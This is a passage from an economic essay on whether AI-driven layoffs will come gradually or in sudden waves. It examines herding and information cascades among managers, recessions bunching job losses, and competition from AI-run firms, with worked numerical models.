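After two cuts, the third manager will cut whatever the third trial shows. Even if that trial suggests not cutting, the chance that cutting pays is still 57%, given the combined evidence. The fourth manager realizes that the third would have cut in any case, so learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. The chance that a cascade is wrong is 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. Managers who ignored each other would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps a little. But if 100 managers had shared their trial results, they would almost certainly have got the answer right.

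Such a cascade is easy to reverse because it rests on so little evidence. After a thousand layoffs, outsiders still know only what the first two decisions revealed, which puts the chance that cutting pays at about 75%. If someone then publishes one more trial, no more reliable than the others, and it comes out against cutting, the chance falls to 57%, and any manager whose own trial was also unfavorable will keep the staff. A failed AI project at a well-known company might be enough to stop the layoffs, though it would not restore the jobs already lost. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) contrast this fragility with conformity that rests on penalties for standing out, which gets harder to break the longer it lasts. If firms hold back because they fear blame, one bad result at a competitor will not restore that restraint once it is gone.

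A cascade can also prevent layoffs. If the first two managers keep their staff, everyone else will too, including the many whose trials went well. One public success could then prompt a lot of them to cut jobs. This is another way a calm labor market can be misleading about what managers privately believe.

Pure cascades like this may be uncommon among employers. The model allows only a yes-or-no choice, whereas a firm can cut 3% of its staff or 30%, and the size of the cut reveals something about its evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, reports that cascades usually disappear when the range of choices is continuous. Banerjee's model is an exception because it rewards only the exactly right choice. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that wrong cascades also cannot form if some people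 may have arbitrarily strong evidence of their own. A firm that has used AI in its own call center for a year has much better evidence than it could get from its rivals' press releases.

However, managers may overrate whoever goes first. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes "fashion leaders", people others believe are slightly better informed. When one of them acts first, everyone else follows at once, so the whole group relies on one person's evidence. Technology companies could easily play this role with AI. In March 2026, after reports that Meta was planning to cut at least 20% of its staff, the Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik warned clients that if Meta succeeded, "others will rush to replicate it" with half-formed plans (Roytburg 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg is poised to finish what Jack Dorsey started*). American Banker quotes a similar fear about Block, that other companies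 would cut first with no real idea how AI would make up the difference.

#### Protecting a reputation

Managers may also copy each other for the sake of their careers. In a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, a manager copies another's earlier decision to seem more capable. Capable managers are likely to read a situation the same way, so agreeing with the others makes a manager look capable. A mistake also damages their reputation less if everyone else made it too.

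This motive may lead a manager to keep staff despite good evidence that AI could replace them, as long as most other firms are keeping theirs. Once most firms are cutting, the same manager may cut despite evidence that AI is not ready. Pfeffer describes boards that ask why the company isn't making layoffs when others are. Such boards would lead even managers who thought layoffs were a mistake to make them.

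If executives copy each other's layoffs mainly to protect their careers, copying should be most common among hired executives, whose boards and analysts compare them with their peers. Founders should be more willing to act alone. Dorsey, who co-founded Block, fits this pattern, but one case is weak evidence. A change in what boards ask could also start or stop a wave of layoffs, even if AI and public attitudes to layoffs stayed the same.

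#### Waiting for someone else to try it

A large layoff is hard to undo, so an uncertain manager may prefer to let a competitor go first and see what happens, though the company loses the potential savings while it waits. In the cascade model, managers act in a fixed order, but economists have also studied what happens when people can choose when to act.

Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale modeled this kind of waiting in 1994. In their model, which the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues summarizes, some firms get an opportunity to invest, and more of them get it when conditions are good. No firm knows how many others have the opportunity. If all the others invested at once, a firm would do better to wait briefly and count them, but if they all waited, it would learn nothing by waiting too. Each firm therefore invests immediately with some probability and otherwise waits. When few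 invest, the rest take it as bad news and may stop investing altogether. Managers could similarly take a lack of layoffs elsewhere as a sign that AI doesn't work, when many of the other firms are also just waiting.

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, also writing in 1994, studied firms that already have projects under way, receive private news about them over time, and can see whether other firms are continuing. In their model, the firms continue for a long while, and then many abandon their projects at about the same time. By the end, they have gathered enough information to make the right choice. In a 1997 model by Jianbo Zhang, the burst rests on weaker evidence. Each firm knows how good its own information is but not how good the others' is. The best-informed firm has the least to gain from waiting, so it moves first, and all the others immediately follow, relying on that one firm's evidence.

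These models produce a long calm and then a sudden burst of layoffs even if nobody minds laying people off. Managers who fear blame should follow as soon as a competitor announces layoffs, while those who want to learn from the competitor have to wait for its results, perhaps for several quarters, and will not follow if they are bad. Shmulik's warning about Meta fits the learning explanation, since it depended on Meta's success.

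Layoffs need not come in bursts even when firms learn from one another. Faruk Gul and Russell Lundholm found in 1995 that when more than two people can each choose an action of any size, they mostly act at different times. Firms that can start with a small cut and enlarge it later may also spread out their layoffs in this way.

### How strong the imitation has to be

A simple example shows when blame leads to a wave and when it only causes delay. The numbers are invented and serve purely as an illustration. Let s be what AI would save a firm by replacing a certain group of workers, and let k be the stigma cost if it were the only firm to do so. Let x be the share of firms that have already cut, and b the fraction of the stigma cost that vanishes once every firm has. A firm cuts when

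s ≥ k(1 − bx).

The saving s is the same for every firm and rises as AI improves. The stigma cost k is spread evenly across firms, from 0.5 to 1.5.

If b = 0, other firms' layoffs make no difference. Stigma alone then delays the layoffs and spreads them out. Without it, every firm would cut jobs as soon as s rose above zero, but stigma keeps them all from cutting until s reaches 0.5. After that, another tenth of the firms cut with each 0.1 rise in s, and the last one cuts when s is 1.5.

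If b = 1, the stigma disappears completely once everyone has cut. At any moment, the firms willing to cut are those whose k is at most s/(1 − x), and they make up a share of s/(1 − x) − 0.5. Cutting pauses when that share equals x, the share that has already cut, which happens when

s = (0.5 + x)(1 − x).

When s is 0.5, no firm has cut jobs. By 0.54, 10% of firms have, rising to 20% at 0.56 and 25% at 0.5625. The right-hand side never exceeds 0.5625, so once s rises above that, each layoff makes enough others worthwhile that the remaining 75% of firms all follow. The saving from AI grows by only about an eighth between the first layoff and the last.

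For values of b in between, the condition becomes s = (0.5 + x)(1 − bx), and the right-hand side peaks at x = 1/(2b) − 1/4. This peak falls below x = 1 only if b is above 0.4. When b is 0.5, three-quarters of firms cut gradually and only the last quarter cut all at once. When b is below 0.4, layoffs speed up but there is no jump.

The jump looks less abrupt if firms need time to react. Suppose s starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 a quarter, and managers respond to the layoffs other firms had made by the end of the previous quarter. The share of firms that have cut jobs then grows as follows.

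| Quarters after s reaches 0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.4 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 43% |
| 6 | 30% | 42% | 100% |
| 11 | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With b = 1, more than half of all firms cut jobs in the fifth and sixth quarters, although AI is improving no faster than before. Without imitation, only a tenth do so in those quarters. But the three cases look almost the same after two quarters, so an observer with only the early figures could not tell which case was under way.

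Whether b exceeds 0.4 in reality depends on what the stigma cost consists of. Bad publicity and trouble with recruiting depend largely on how a firm compares with others, so they should fade as layoffs become common. Managers may not feel much less guilty about layoffs just because other managers have made them too. The damage to morale could shrink or grow, because employees who see layoffs everywhere have fewer other jobs to go to but also more reason to think they will be next.

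The critical value of b also depends on how much firms differ. A jump would require b to be above about 0.29 if k ran only from 0.75 to 1.25, and above about 0.15 if k ran from 0.9 to 1.1. Identical firms would all cut at the same moment even without imitation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models identical firms, each of which gains by automating regardless of what the others do. The model covers only a single period, so it addresses whether firms replace workers, not when. Real firms also differ in s, which the example holds equal. AI may save a great deal at a call center and very little at a nursing home, and such differences make a jump across the whole economy less likely than one within an industry.

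The example also assumes that firms still have surplus workers after attrition. Even then, a wave of layoffs follows only if other firms' layoffs reduce the stigma by an amount that is large compared with the differences among firms. If the reduction is small, firms will lay off their surplus workers gradually unless an outside event, such as a recession, makes many of them cut at once. In *Technology Moves Gradually. Job Losses Often Don't*, Labor Matters (2026) expects most of the losses to come in a recession.

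## The case that recessions bunch the losses

A recession could cause a wave of layoffs even if firms don't copy each other. It is a common shock, an event that hits many firms at once and makes them act alike, so firms that have been postponing cuts may all make them within the same few months.

### Why firms cut in a slump

Replacing workers with AI disrupts a business. Suppose reorganizing a department stops half its work for a month. This might cost $2 million in lost sales when the firm has more orders than it can fill, but almost nothing when half the department is already idle. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) lists several economic models in which firms therefore wait for a recession to reorganize. In other models it cites, managers turn from growth to efficiency when sales fall, or older and less productive firms close, which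 ends jobs without anyone having to decide on layoffs.

A firm that is short of cash is also less able to keep paying people it doesn't need, and it can expect less blame for letting them go. The labor economist Gad Levanon argues in Labor Matters that recessions provide "the urgency, the cover, and the permission" for cuts that were already possible. Weingarden suggests that layoffs during a recession may also do less harm to the remaining staff's effort.

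The invented numbers from the imitation example can illustrate the effect on timing. In the version without imitation, a firm cuts jobs once the saving from AI, s, reaches its stigma cost, k, which is spread evenly across firms from 0.5 to 1.5. When s is 0.7, 20% of firms have cut. Suppose a short recession then lowers every firm's k by 30%. Every firm whose k was 1.0 or less now has a k of 0.7 or less, so those that haven't already cut jobs do so. The share that have cut jumps from 20% to 50%.

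When the recession ends and k returns to normal, the layoffs stop, because every firm that would have cut jobs before s reached 1.0 has already done so. Layoffs resume when s reaches 1.0, which takes about six quarters if s rises by 0.05 a quarter. By then half of the firms would have cut jobs even without a recession, so the recession has brought layoffs forward without adding to them. Over several recessions, employment in these jobs would fall in steps, with flat stretches in between.

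### Steps in the employment record

Routine jobs in the United States, such as clerk or machine operator, disappeared in bursts. Much of the work in these jobs follows set procedures that a machine or a program can take over. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all the employment lost in routine occupations was lost in downturns. According to NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026), they calculated that 88% of the fall in the share of Americans with such jobs between 1990 and 2017 came during recessions or in the months just before or after them. The three recessions themselves took up less than three of those 27 years.

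Jaimovich and Siu also offer an explanation for jobless recoveries, in which output picks up after a recession but employment does not. In the two years after a recession ended, US employment used to grow by a little over 5%, but after recessions since 1990 it has grown by just under 1%, according to figures cited in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017). Jaimovich and Siu find that routine occupations account for the slowdown. Employers seem to have used recessions to cut these jobs permanently.

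Levanon describes the same pattern in manufacturing, which lost roughly 7 million jobs between 1979 and 2010. Most of the losses came during the recessions of 1981–82, 2001 and 2008–09 and in the year or two after each. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* puts the loss closer to 8 million, in five drops that each coincided with a recession. Office and administrative support lost more than 2 million jobs during and after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and declined much less in between. It has never returned to its 2000 peak. Robots, software and offshoring were available throughout, so Levanon concludes that employers often did not decide to use them until a recession came.

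However, steps like these can appear even if firms never postpone anything. *Rising Unemployment Risks* (O'Trakoun, 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, compares US recessions since 1953. Unemployment typically stays roughly flat in the year before a recession. It climbs steeply once the recession starts, because layoffs rise just as hiring falls, and then comes down slowly. This pattern predates office computers, so it doesn't depend on automation.

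Combining this cycle with a steady decline makes employment fall in steps. Suppose technology removes 1% of routine jobs every year. Once a decade, a recession removes another 4% a year for two years, and the recovery restores 1% a year for the next eight. Routine employment then falls by 5% in each recession year and stays level in all the others. The entire decline happens in recessions, even though technology removes jobs at a constant pace and no firm has postponed layoffs. The 88% figure is therefore weaker evidence for postponed layoffs than it looks.

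### Job ads where the Great Recession hit hardest

A better test is to compare places that had access to the same technology but had recessions of different severity. Hershbein and Kahn did this with nearly 100 million online job ads from 2007 and 2010–2015, collected by the firm Burning Glass Technologies. They compared how the ads changed in US metropolitan areas that lost many jobs in the Great Recession of 2007–09 with how they changed in areas that lost fewer.

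In hard-hit areas, job ads became about 5 percentage points (16%) more likely to ask for education and experience, and 2 to 3 points (8% to 12%) more likely to ask for cognitive or computer skills. Most of this increase lasted until at least the end of 2015, by which time most measures of the local job market had caught up with other areas. Firms in hard-hit areas also bought relatively more personal computers after the recession, and firms that invested more were more likely to raise their requirements.

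The recession seems to have sped up a lasting change in how firms worked. Hershbein and Kahn found that the firms that raised their hiring requirements early in the recovery kept them high, and the result held when they adjusted for the supply of skilled workers. Equitable Growth's *Technological change and upskilling in the labor market* describes another explanation, that employers might have become pickier only because they had so many applicants. In that case, they should have relaxed their requirements once applicants became scarcer.

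Whether the recession sped up job losses depended on the kind of job. In routine manual work, such as factory production, the risk of layoff rose sharply in hard-hit areas and employment stayed low. In clerical, administrative and sales work, the risk rose only modestly, and hard-hit areas lost no more of these jobs than other areas did. Employers in hard-hit areas demanded more skill from office staff and paid them relatively more.

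This is compatible with Levanon's figure of 2 million lost office jobs, because Hershbein and Kahn compare areas with each other and would miss a loss that was equally large everywhere. A national company might have cut clerks at all its offices at once. But if recessions cause firms to cut office jobs, a worse recession should cause more cuts, and in these data it didn't. Office work is also the closest precedent for what AI might do.

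The job-ad data also has gaps. Hershbein and Kahn had no ads from 2008 or 2009, so they could not observe the change as it happened. Online ads at the time also overrepresented skilled jobs.

### Trade, housing and other countries

Manufacturing is a poor guide to automation because so many of its jobs were lost to foreign competition. Fortune (2026) attributes 59.3% of US manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019 to the surge in Chinese production. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which was also a recession year, so trade could explain much of the drop that began around then. Levanon's account of the timing could still be partly right, since a firm can postpone moving production abroad just as it can postpone buying robots. But an owner who closes a factory because its customers now buy Chinese goods hasn't been postponing that cut.

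Housing causes a similar problem for 2008. The collapse in house building before the Great Recession put many construction workers out of work. Researchers often count building trades as routine manual work, so a housing bust can look like a burst of automation. Hershbein and Kahn adjusted for the mix of firms and occupations in the job ads, so trade and housing are less of a problem for their main result. However, that result is about the skills employers wanted, not the number of jobs they cut.

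The most serious objection comes from evidence in other countries, which had the same computers and robots. Graetz and Michaels studied 28 industries across 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. They reasoned that if technology causes jobless recoveries, industries that rely heavily on routine work should have recovered more slowly after 1985, as computers spread, than they had before.

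In the United States, after 1985, growth in hours worked during the first year of recovery worsened by about 2 percentage points, relative to the average industry, for an industry one standard deviation more routine than average. Across all 17 countries, the corresponding figure was about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Job losses in routine industries during the recessions themselves were also no larger than before 1985.

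A new technology and a recession are evidently not enough to produce a wave of layoffs. Graetz and Michaels suggest several factors that might set the United States apart, including extended unemployment benefits, the decline of unions, and differences in how firms adopt technology. If weaker unions made it easier for American firms to use recessions to cut jobs, the recession view could hold in the United States but not in countries where employees have more protection.

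Graetz and Michaels also found that, over the long run, employment in routine industries grew more slowly after 1985 in the United States but not in the other countries. This makes the international test less decisive, because those countries may have had less of a decline for recessions to bunch together. Even so, they found no sign that countries with a larger long-run decline had worse recoveries in routine industries.

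### Could it happen to white-collar work?

Gita Gopinath, then the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, discussed this risk in a May 2024 speech, *Crisis Amplifier?* (IMF, 2024). She warned that AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a "deep and prolonged economic crisis", partly through its effect on jobs, according to Axios' *How AI could roil the next economic crisis* (2024). That November, she said that profitable companies invest in AI but keep their workers until a recession, when they let them go and some of the jobs never come back (Confino, *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption*, 2024). If she is right, policymakers can learn little about job losses in a recession from their absence in good times.

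Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge of millions* quotes a more specific prediction from Murat Tasci, an economist at JPMorgan. Tasci thinks the next recession might displace many workers in "non-routine cognitive" occupations, meaning office and professional jobs that call for judgment, which earlier automation mostly spared. Tasci gives the opportunity-cost argument described above, that firms lose less output by adapting to automation when they have little to produce.

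Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, has tried to measure how much recessions add to job losses from technology. He looked at 25 occupations that past technologies had disrupted, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Employment in those occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would therefore be associated with an extra 12% loss. Part of this may be the ordinary effect of a recession, since most kinds of employment fall when unemployment rises.

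Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers, a figure he earlier put at about 15 million people over a decade. If half of them were laid off during a two-year slump, layoffs would rise by about 310,000 a month, or about a fifth, from the 1.6 million that were normal in September 2026. That is well below the 50% rise that would count as a wave across the whole economy, although the ordinary layoffs of a recession would add to it. The rise could be much steeper in finance or professional services, where AI can do more of the work.

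These forecasts assume that firms will enter the next recession with many cuts already possible but not yet made. Jobs for experienced workers in exposed occupations are still growing, which gives some reason to doubt this. A firm that hasn't worked out how to run a department with AI can't easily do so during a slump. NPR adds that businesses may have less money to invest in AI during a downturn, and Graetz and Michaels found that investment in information technology tended to fall in recessions. Money may matter less for AI than it did for industrial robots, because a firm can rent AI by the month instead of buying machinery.

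AI could also cause the recession. AI companies have borrowed heavily, and NPR describes how a bust could lead to a wider slump. The fall in AI shares in late 2026 made that more likely. The price competition that ruins some AI companies could also make AI cheaper for employers, who would then have a stronger reason to replace workers just as their own sales were falling.

### How to tell it from imitation

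If layoffs bunch together across many firms while demand is steady, a recession can't be the cause. That would be the clearest evidence for herding over the recession view, but it wouldn't prove that firms were copying each other. A sudden improvement in AI or a rise in interest rates could also make many firms cut jobs at once, even while customers are buying as much as ever.

The two explanations make different predictions about which firms cut jobs in a recession. If each firm responds only to its own troubles, the deepest cuts should come at firms that have lost the most sales or are shortest of cash. If imitation matters, firms with healthy sales should also cut jobs, soon after the rivals they watch do.

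A large wave of layoffs after a small recession would point to imitation, even though the recession had set it off. In the example, when s is 0.54, 4% of firms have cut jobs if there is no imitation (b = 0), and 10% have if the stigma disappears once everyone has cut (b = 1). Suppose a mild slump then lowers k by 5%. Without imitation, about another 3% of firms cut jobs. With imitation, the remaining 90% all do, because the slump has pushed the industry past the point where each layoff makes enough others worthwhile to keep the wave going.

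## The case that competition makes displacement sudden

Competition could cause sudden job losses even if managers didn't mind layoffs and ignored what other firms did. If a rival uses AI in place of most employees and charges much less, firms with large staffs have to match its prices or lose customers.

A company can match a cheaper rival's prices without cutting jobs only until the discount uses up its profit margin. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million and spends $60 million on staff and $30 million on other things, which leaves $10 million in profit. If an AI-based rival charges 10% less, the company can match the price, sell the same amount and break even without cutting a job. If the rival charges 20% less, matching it means losing $10 million a year unless the company cuts its staff costs by a sixth. At the 12% turnover rate used earlier, a year of not replacing people who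 leave wouldn't cut costs by that much.

### What AI would need to run a firm

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind work out when such a rival could win. They treat a firm as a group of people, AI agents or both, and distinguish competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. Higher competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in small and large firms. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before extra members start to get in each other's way.

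Their numerical example has 14 people. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six are writers with the reverse, and two are coordinators with a skill of 1 at both. A firm needs both skills, so its competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and average writing, which gives most weight to the weaker of the two. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. A firm with m members and average coordination y produces, per member,

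L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1).

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the net loss from dealing with more colleagues. Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so the best size for their firms is six members, each producing about 13.8 units. If y is above 1, the loss turns into a gain and a larger firm always produces more per member. Imas and colleagues call AI with this ability "supercooperative", and in their model a single AI firm would supply almost all of a large enough market.

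The supply of people is fixed, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI agent as it likes, at a cost of 1 each. When the AI is only as good as the average person working alone, teams of coders and writers still outperform it, and all 14 people keep their jobs. But the AI firms' output lowers prices, and the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90. In a post about the paper, Imas predicted that AI's effects would probably appear in wages before employment. There are slight signs of this in research that Imas and colleagues cite, where starting wages in exposed occupations fell by 4.2% while senior pay held steady or rose.

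### Why replacement can be continuous or abrupt

To follow the transition, Imas and colleagues raise the lowest wage people will accept to 1, the cost of an AI copy, and then improve the AI in two ways.

In one version, people and AI work in the same firm, and the AI coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators (0.96 against 0.97). As the AI's skill at both tasks rises from 3 to about 3.3, the number of specialists the firm employs falls gradually from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to zero. Each improvement makes a few more of them too expensive, while the rest stay for a while because they are still far better than the AI at one of the tasks.

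In the other version, people and AI work in separate firms, and the AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination improves. By the formula above, an AI firm can produce at most 12.2 units per copy when coordination is 0.80, 13.7 when it is 0.85 and 15.6 when it is 0.90. Since a person and a copy both cost 1, human firms survive until AI firms pass 13.8 units per copy, which happens when coordination is just above 0.85. Employment of specialists then drops from twelve to zero, even though the AI is still well short of supercooperative and its output is only slightly cheaper than people's.

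Proposition 5 of the paper extends these results to any economy with one type of worker. It depends on how a firm's maximum output per member, at its best size, changes with the share of people in the firm.

Replacement is gradual if a mixed firm always does better than the corresponding average of an all-human firm and an all-AI firm (that is, if the curve is strictly concave). The AI must also improve without jumps, and every mix of people and AI must have a single best size, below some common limit, that the market and the supply of workers can accommodate. Output, employment and firm size then all change continuously. The last people lose their jobs when adding a person to an all-AI firm is no longer worth the lowest wage that anyone will accept.

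Replacement is sudden if mixed firms always do worse than that average (a strictly convex curve), if all-human and all-AI firms can both reach their best sizes, and if all-AI firms are already in business. Under these conditions, everyone has a job until AI firms produce more per dollar than human firms would if they paid the lowest wage workers will accept, at which point everyone loses their job.

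Mixing people and AI works well when they are good at different things. It can work badly when one of them is better at both the tasks and coordination. The balance can also change, as it does in one of the paper's examples when AI coordination improves. An economy could therefore lose some jobs gradually and then the rest all at once.

"Gradual" and "sudden" here describe how employment responds to better AI, not how long the response takes. In the gradual example, a 10% improvement in the AI's skill eliminates every specialist job at the firm. If that improvement took six months, the layoffs could easily look like a wave. Conversely, job losses that are sudden in the model could take years in practice, because the model moves straight from one equilibrium to the next and omits the time AI firms might need to find customers.

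The abrupt drop also depends on all the human firms being equally productive. If teams in different industries produced anywhere from 12 to 16 units per member, AI firms would undercut them one after another as coordination rose from about 0.79 to 0.91. A wave requires many firms to be undercut at similar levels of coordination, just as it requires many managers to have similar switching points.

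Falling pay might give workers some warning, but employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff. Under the proposition's wage formula, the specialists earn about 1.13 when AI coordination is 0.80, and their pay falls to 1 just as their jobs disappear. A firm that kept paying 1.13 would lose to AI firms sooner, and its employees would get no warning from their paychecks.

### How well AI agents work together

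AI agents still coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by only 39% to 60%. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that performance can rise with the first few extra agents and then fall. On logic problems, one older model's accuracy dropped by 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of agents that write software together, teams with an assigned leader succeeded no more reliably than teams without one.

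Training can improve coordination. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained an AI model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The company did better than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 percentage points. Two models without this training mostly did worse when organized in the same way. A single agent allowed to write as much text recovered about four-fifths of the company's gain, so most of the benefit was speed. The company reached similar scores in about a third of the time. A business could win customers by being faster, even if its work were no better. The company structure did not help on coding, though, where AI agents are most widely used.

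Some much larger teams of agents have succeeded. According to Zarov and colleagues, a group of around 10,000 agents running at once produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. But in a September 2026 interview cited by Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. A mathematical proof is also easier to divide and check than the work of running an insurance company.

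A large enough fall in the price of AI could let AI firms undercut human ones without coordinating any better. In the numerical example, halving the cost of a copy lowers the level of coordination they need from 0.85 to about 0.43. The example's numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how close real firms are to that threshold.

### How fast customers could move

Today's AI-based firms still employ people. Imas and colleagues cite a finding that startups built around AI have 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same age. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) predicts a much bigger difference on theoretical grounds. Each engineer with AI agents produces more work, which colleagues then have to integrate, so small teams gain the most. It estimates that five engineers with AI can match fifty without it.

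Layoffs at established firms depend more on how fast new rivals take their customers than on how many people those rivals employ. In an industry with 100,000 jobs where AI-based firms win 10% of the business each year, the established firms would need about 10,000 fewer people after a year. If 12% of their workers leave each year anyway, they could make that cut by not replacing most of them. The industry would lose 2,500 jobs if the new firms needed 25% fewer staff for the same sales and so hired 7,500 people, or 9,000 jobs if they needed 90% fewer and hired 1,000. The established firms could avoid layoffs in either case, but not if the new firms won 30% of the business in a year.

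Customers have switched quickly in online freelancing, where a client can choose a different supplier for every job. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which the number of jobs and freelancers' earnings fell after AI tools appeared, and the remaining ads shifted toward complex work. They see this as a very small-scale version of AI firms replacing other businesses, since a freelancer is a one-person business with no advantage in coordination.

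Most businesses are better protected. Contracts delay customers from leaving, but not by enough to prevent layoffs on their own. If all customers had three-year contracts that expired at a steady rate, a rival they all preferred could still win a third of the business in a year. Licenses and trust are stronger barriers. A new bank needs a regulator's approval and depositors who believe their money is safe, and a company may be reluctant to leave an auditor who has known its accounts for twenty years. Established firms can also use the delay to adopt AI themselves, which would make them mixed firms that lose jobs more gradually.

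Imas and colleagues accept that regulation, rigid supply contracts, limited capacity and competition among AI providers would probably stop a single AI firm from taking over a market. Their model assumes that firms can run any number of AI copies at the same price, but if many firms tried to replace their staff in the same year, a chip shortage could raise the price and slow them all down well before any one firm took over. Sudden displacement through competition is therefore most plausible in work that is bought job by job, needs no license and is easy to check, such as translation or routine design. It is much less plausible in banking or health care.

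### A race without imitation

Established firms can also push one another to replace workers, even without a new rival. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes firms whose customers include one another's employees. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but shares the loss of that worker's spending with its competitors.

For example, if ten identical firms each pay a worker $100 a day for a job that AI could do for $40, a firm that switches to AI saves $60 a day. The worker it replaces spends $80 a day less on the ten firms' products. Each firm loses a tenth of those sales, or $8, so the firm that switched comes out $52 ahead. If all ten replace a worker, each saves $60 but loses $80 in sales, and ends up $20 worse off than if none had.

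In general, let s be the saving per job, N the number of firms and ℓ the spending lost per job. The lost spending is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of their income that workers spend on these firms' products, and η is the share of lost income that they recover through new jobs or benefits. If every job is equally easy to automate, a firm gains by automating when s > ℓ/N, or equivalently when

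N > ℓ/s.

Automation leaves the firms collectively worse off if the saving, s, is less than the lost spending, ℓ. In the example ℓ/s is 1.33, so even two competitors would automate and both end up worse off. A monopolist would not, because it would bear the entire loss of spending.

This is a race without herding, because layoffs elsewhere don't affect a firm's decision to make its own. They reduce its sales by the same amount either way, so it gains $52 by replacing a worker whether the other nine firms hold back or all do the same. A public promise of restraint would therefore achieve little, since each firm would gain $52 by breaking it. Under the stigma argument, by contrast, a firm needs to see enough others cut first.

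The paper's illustrative numbers give a milder result. AI does a $100 job for $30, so a firm saves $70 per job (s). Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of that income, so the firms together lose $35 in sales per job (ℓ). The cost of handing a task over to AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. With seven firms, each one bears $5 of the lost sales per job and automates until the next task would cost $65 to hand over, which is at 65% of tasks. Their combined profit would be highest at 35%. At 65% they still earn more than with no automation, but they get only about a quarter of the gain they would get at 35%.

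The model explains why firms would automate too much, but it doesn't explain why they would start suddenly. In the seven-firm version, each extra dollar of savings raises the share of tasks automated by one percentage point, so steady progress in AI causes steady job losses. A jump occurs if every task is equally easy to automate, but only because the firms are identical and reach the threshold together. A new competitor could also cause a jump. If AI saved $20 a job and the lost spending were $80, four firms would hold back, since each would bear $20 of the loss, as much as it saved. With a fifth firm, each would bear only $16, and all five would automate everything.

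*The AI Layoff Trap* proposes removing the excess with a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss that automating the job causes other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the ten-firm example the tax is $72, more than the saving, so no firm automates. In the seven-firm example it is $30, and firms stop automating at 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the lost spending and therefore the tax needed. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change the outcome in the model, because neither affects what a firm gains by automating one more job.

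Such a tax would be hard to collect because the authorities would have to know which jobs a company had automated, and a vacancy it never filled would leave little evidence. Companies might also move the work abroad. The tax would make layoffs fewer and later, but it would not spread them out, because identical firms with equally easy tasks would still automate at the same time, once s exceeded ℓ.

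### Whether the lost spending comes back

Firms over-automate in this model only if some of the lost spending is never recovered. If displaced workers recovered all their income, ℓ would be zero and firms would not over-automate. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. *The AI Layoff Trap* calls this unlikely because displaced workers have usually had large, lasting earnings losses.

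But the money that workers lose goes to someone else. In the ten-firm example, $60 of each $100 wage becomes profit and $40 goes to AI suppliers. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, and it leaves out the suppliers' spending. If owners do spend on those products, the excess disappears once they spend at least a fraction ℓ/s of the saving. With the paper's illustrative numbers, they would need to spend half the saving, but in the ten-firm example they would need to spend more than the entire saving.

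The severe case is hard to believe for a different reason. It requires workers to spend at least $80 of every $100 they earn on these firms' products, which is plausible only if the firms make up most of the economy. But then the firms would also receive most of what owners, AI suppliers and data center builders spend. For a single industry, λ is likely to be small, and so is the loss from its own layoffs.

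Lower prices can also offset job losses. The basic model holds output fixed, so when spending falls, prices fall and people buy no more than before. In practice, people who pay less for insurance can spend more at restaurants, where AI can do less of the work. But the new jobs may take years to appear and may not suit the people who lost the old ones.

The model's most distinctive prediction is that profits would suffer during mass layoffs, even though cutting costs normally raises them. The paper accepts that displacement has so far been too small to test this. The AI investment that supported US employment in 2026 also offsets some of the lost spending, but it could disappear much faster than displaced workers find new jobs. If it collapsed after firms had automated heavily, they would lose the spending of AI companies as well as that of their former employees. Competition would then have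 deepened the recession in which other firms made their postponed cuts.

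## Are managers reluctant enough to delay cuts?

The stigma and recession arguments both depend on managers being so reluctant to dismiss people that they keep them in jobs AI could do. Most managers do dislike layoffs, but this creates a backlog only if the firm goes on employing people it no longer needs. A manager who dreads a layoff may put it off for years, but may also move it only from December to January, or avoid it by not replacing people who leave.

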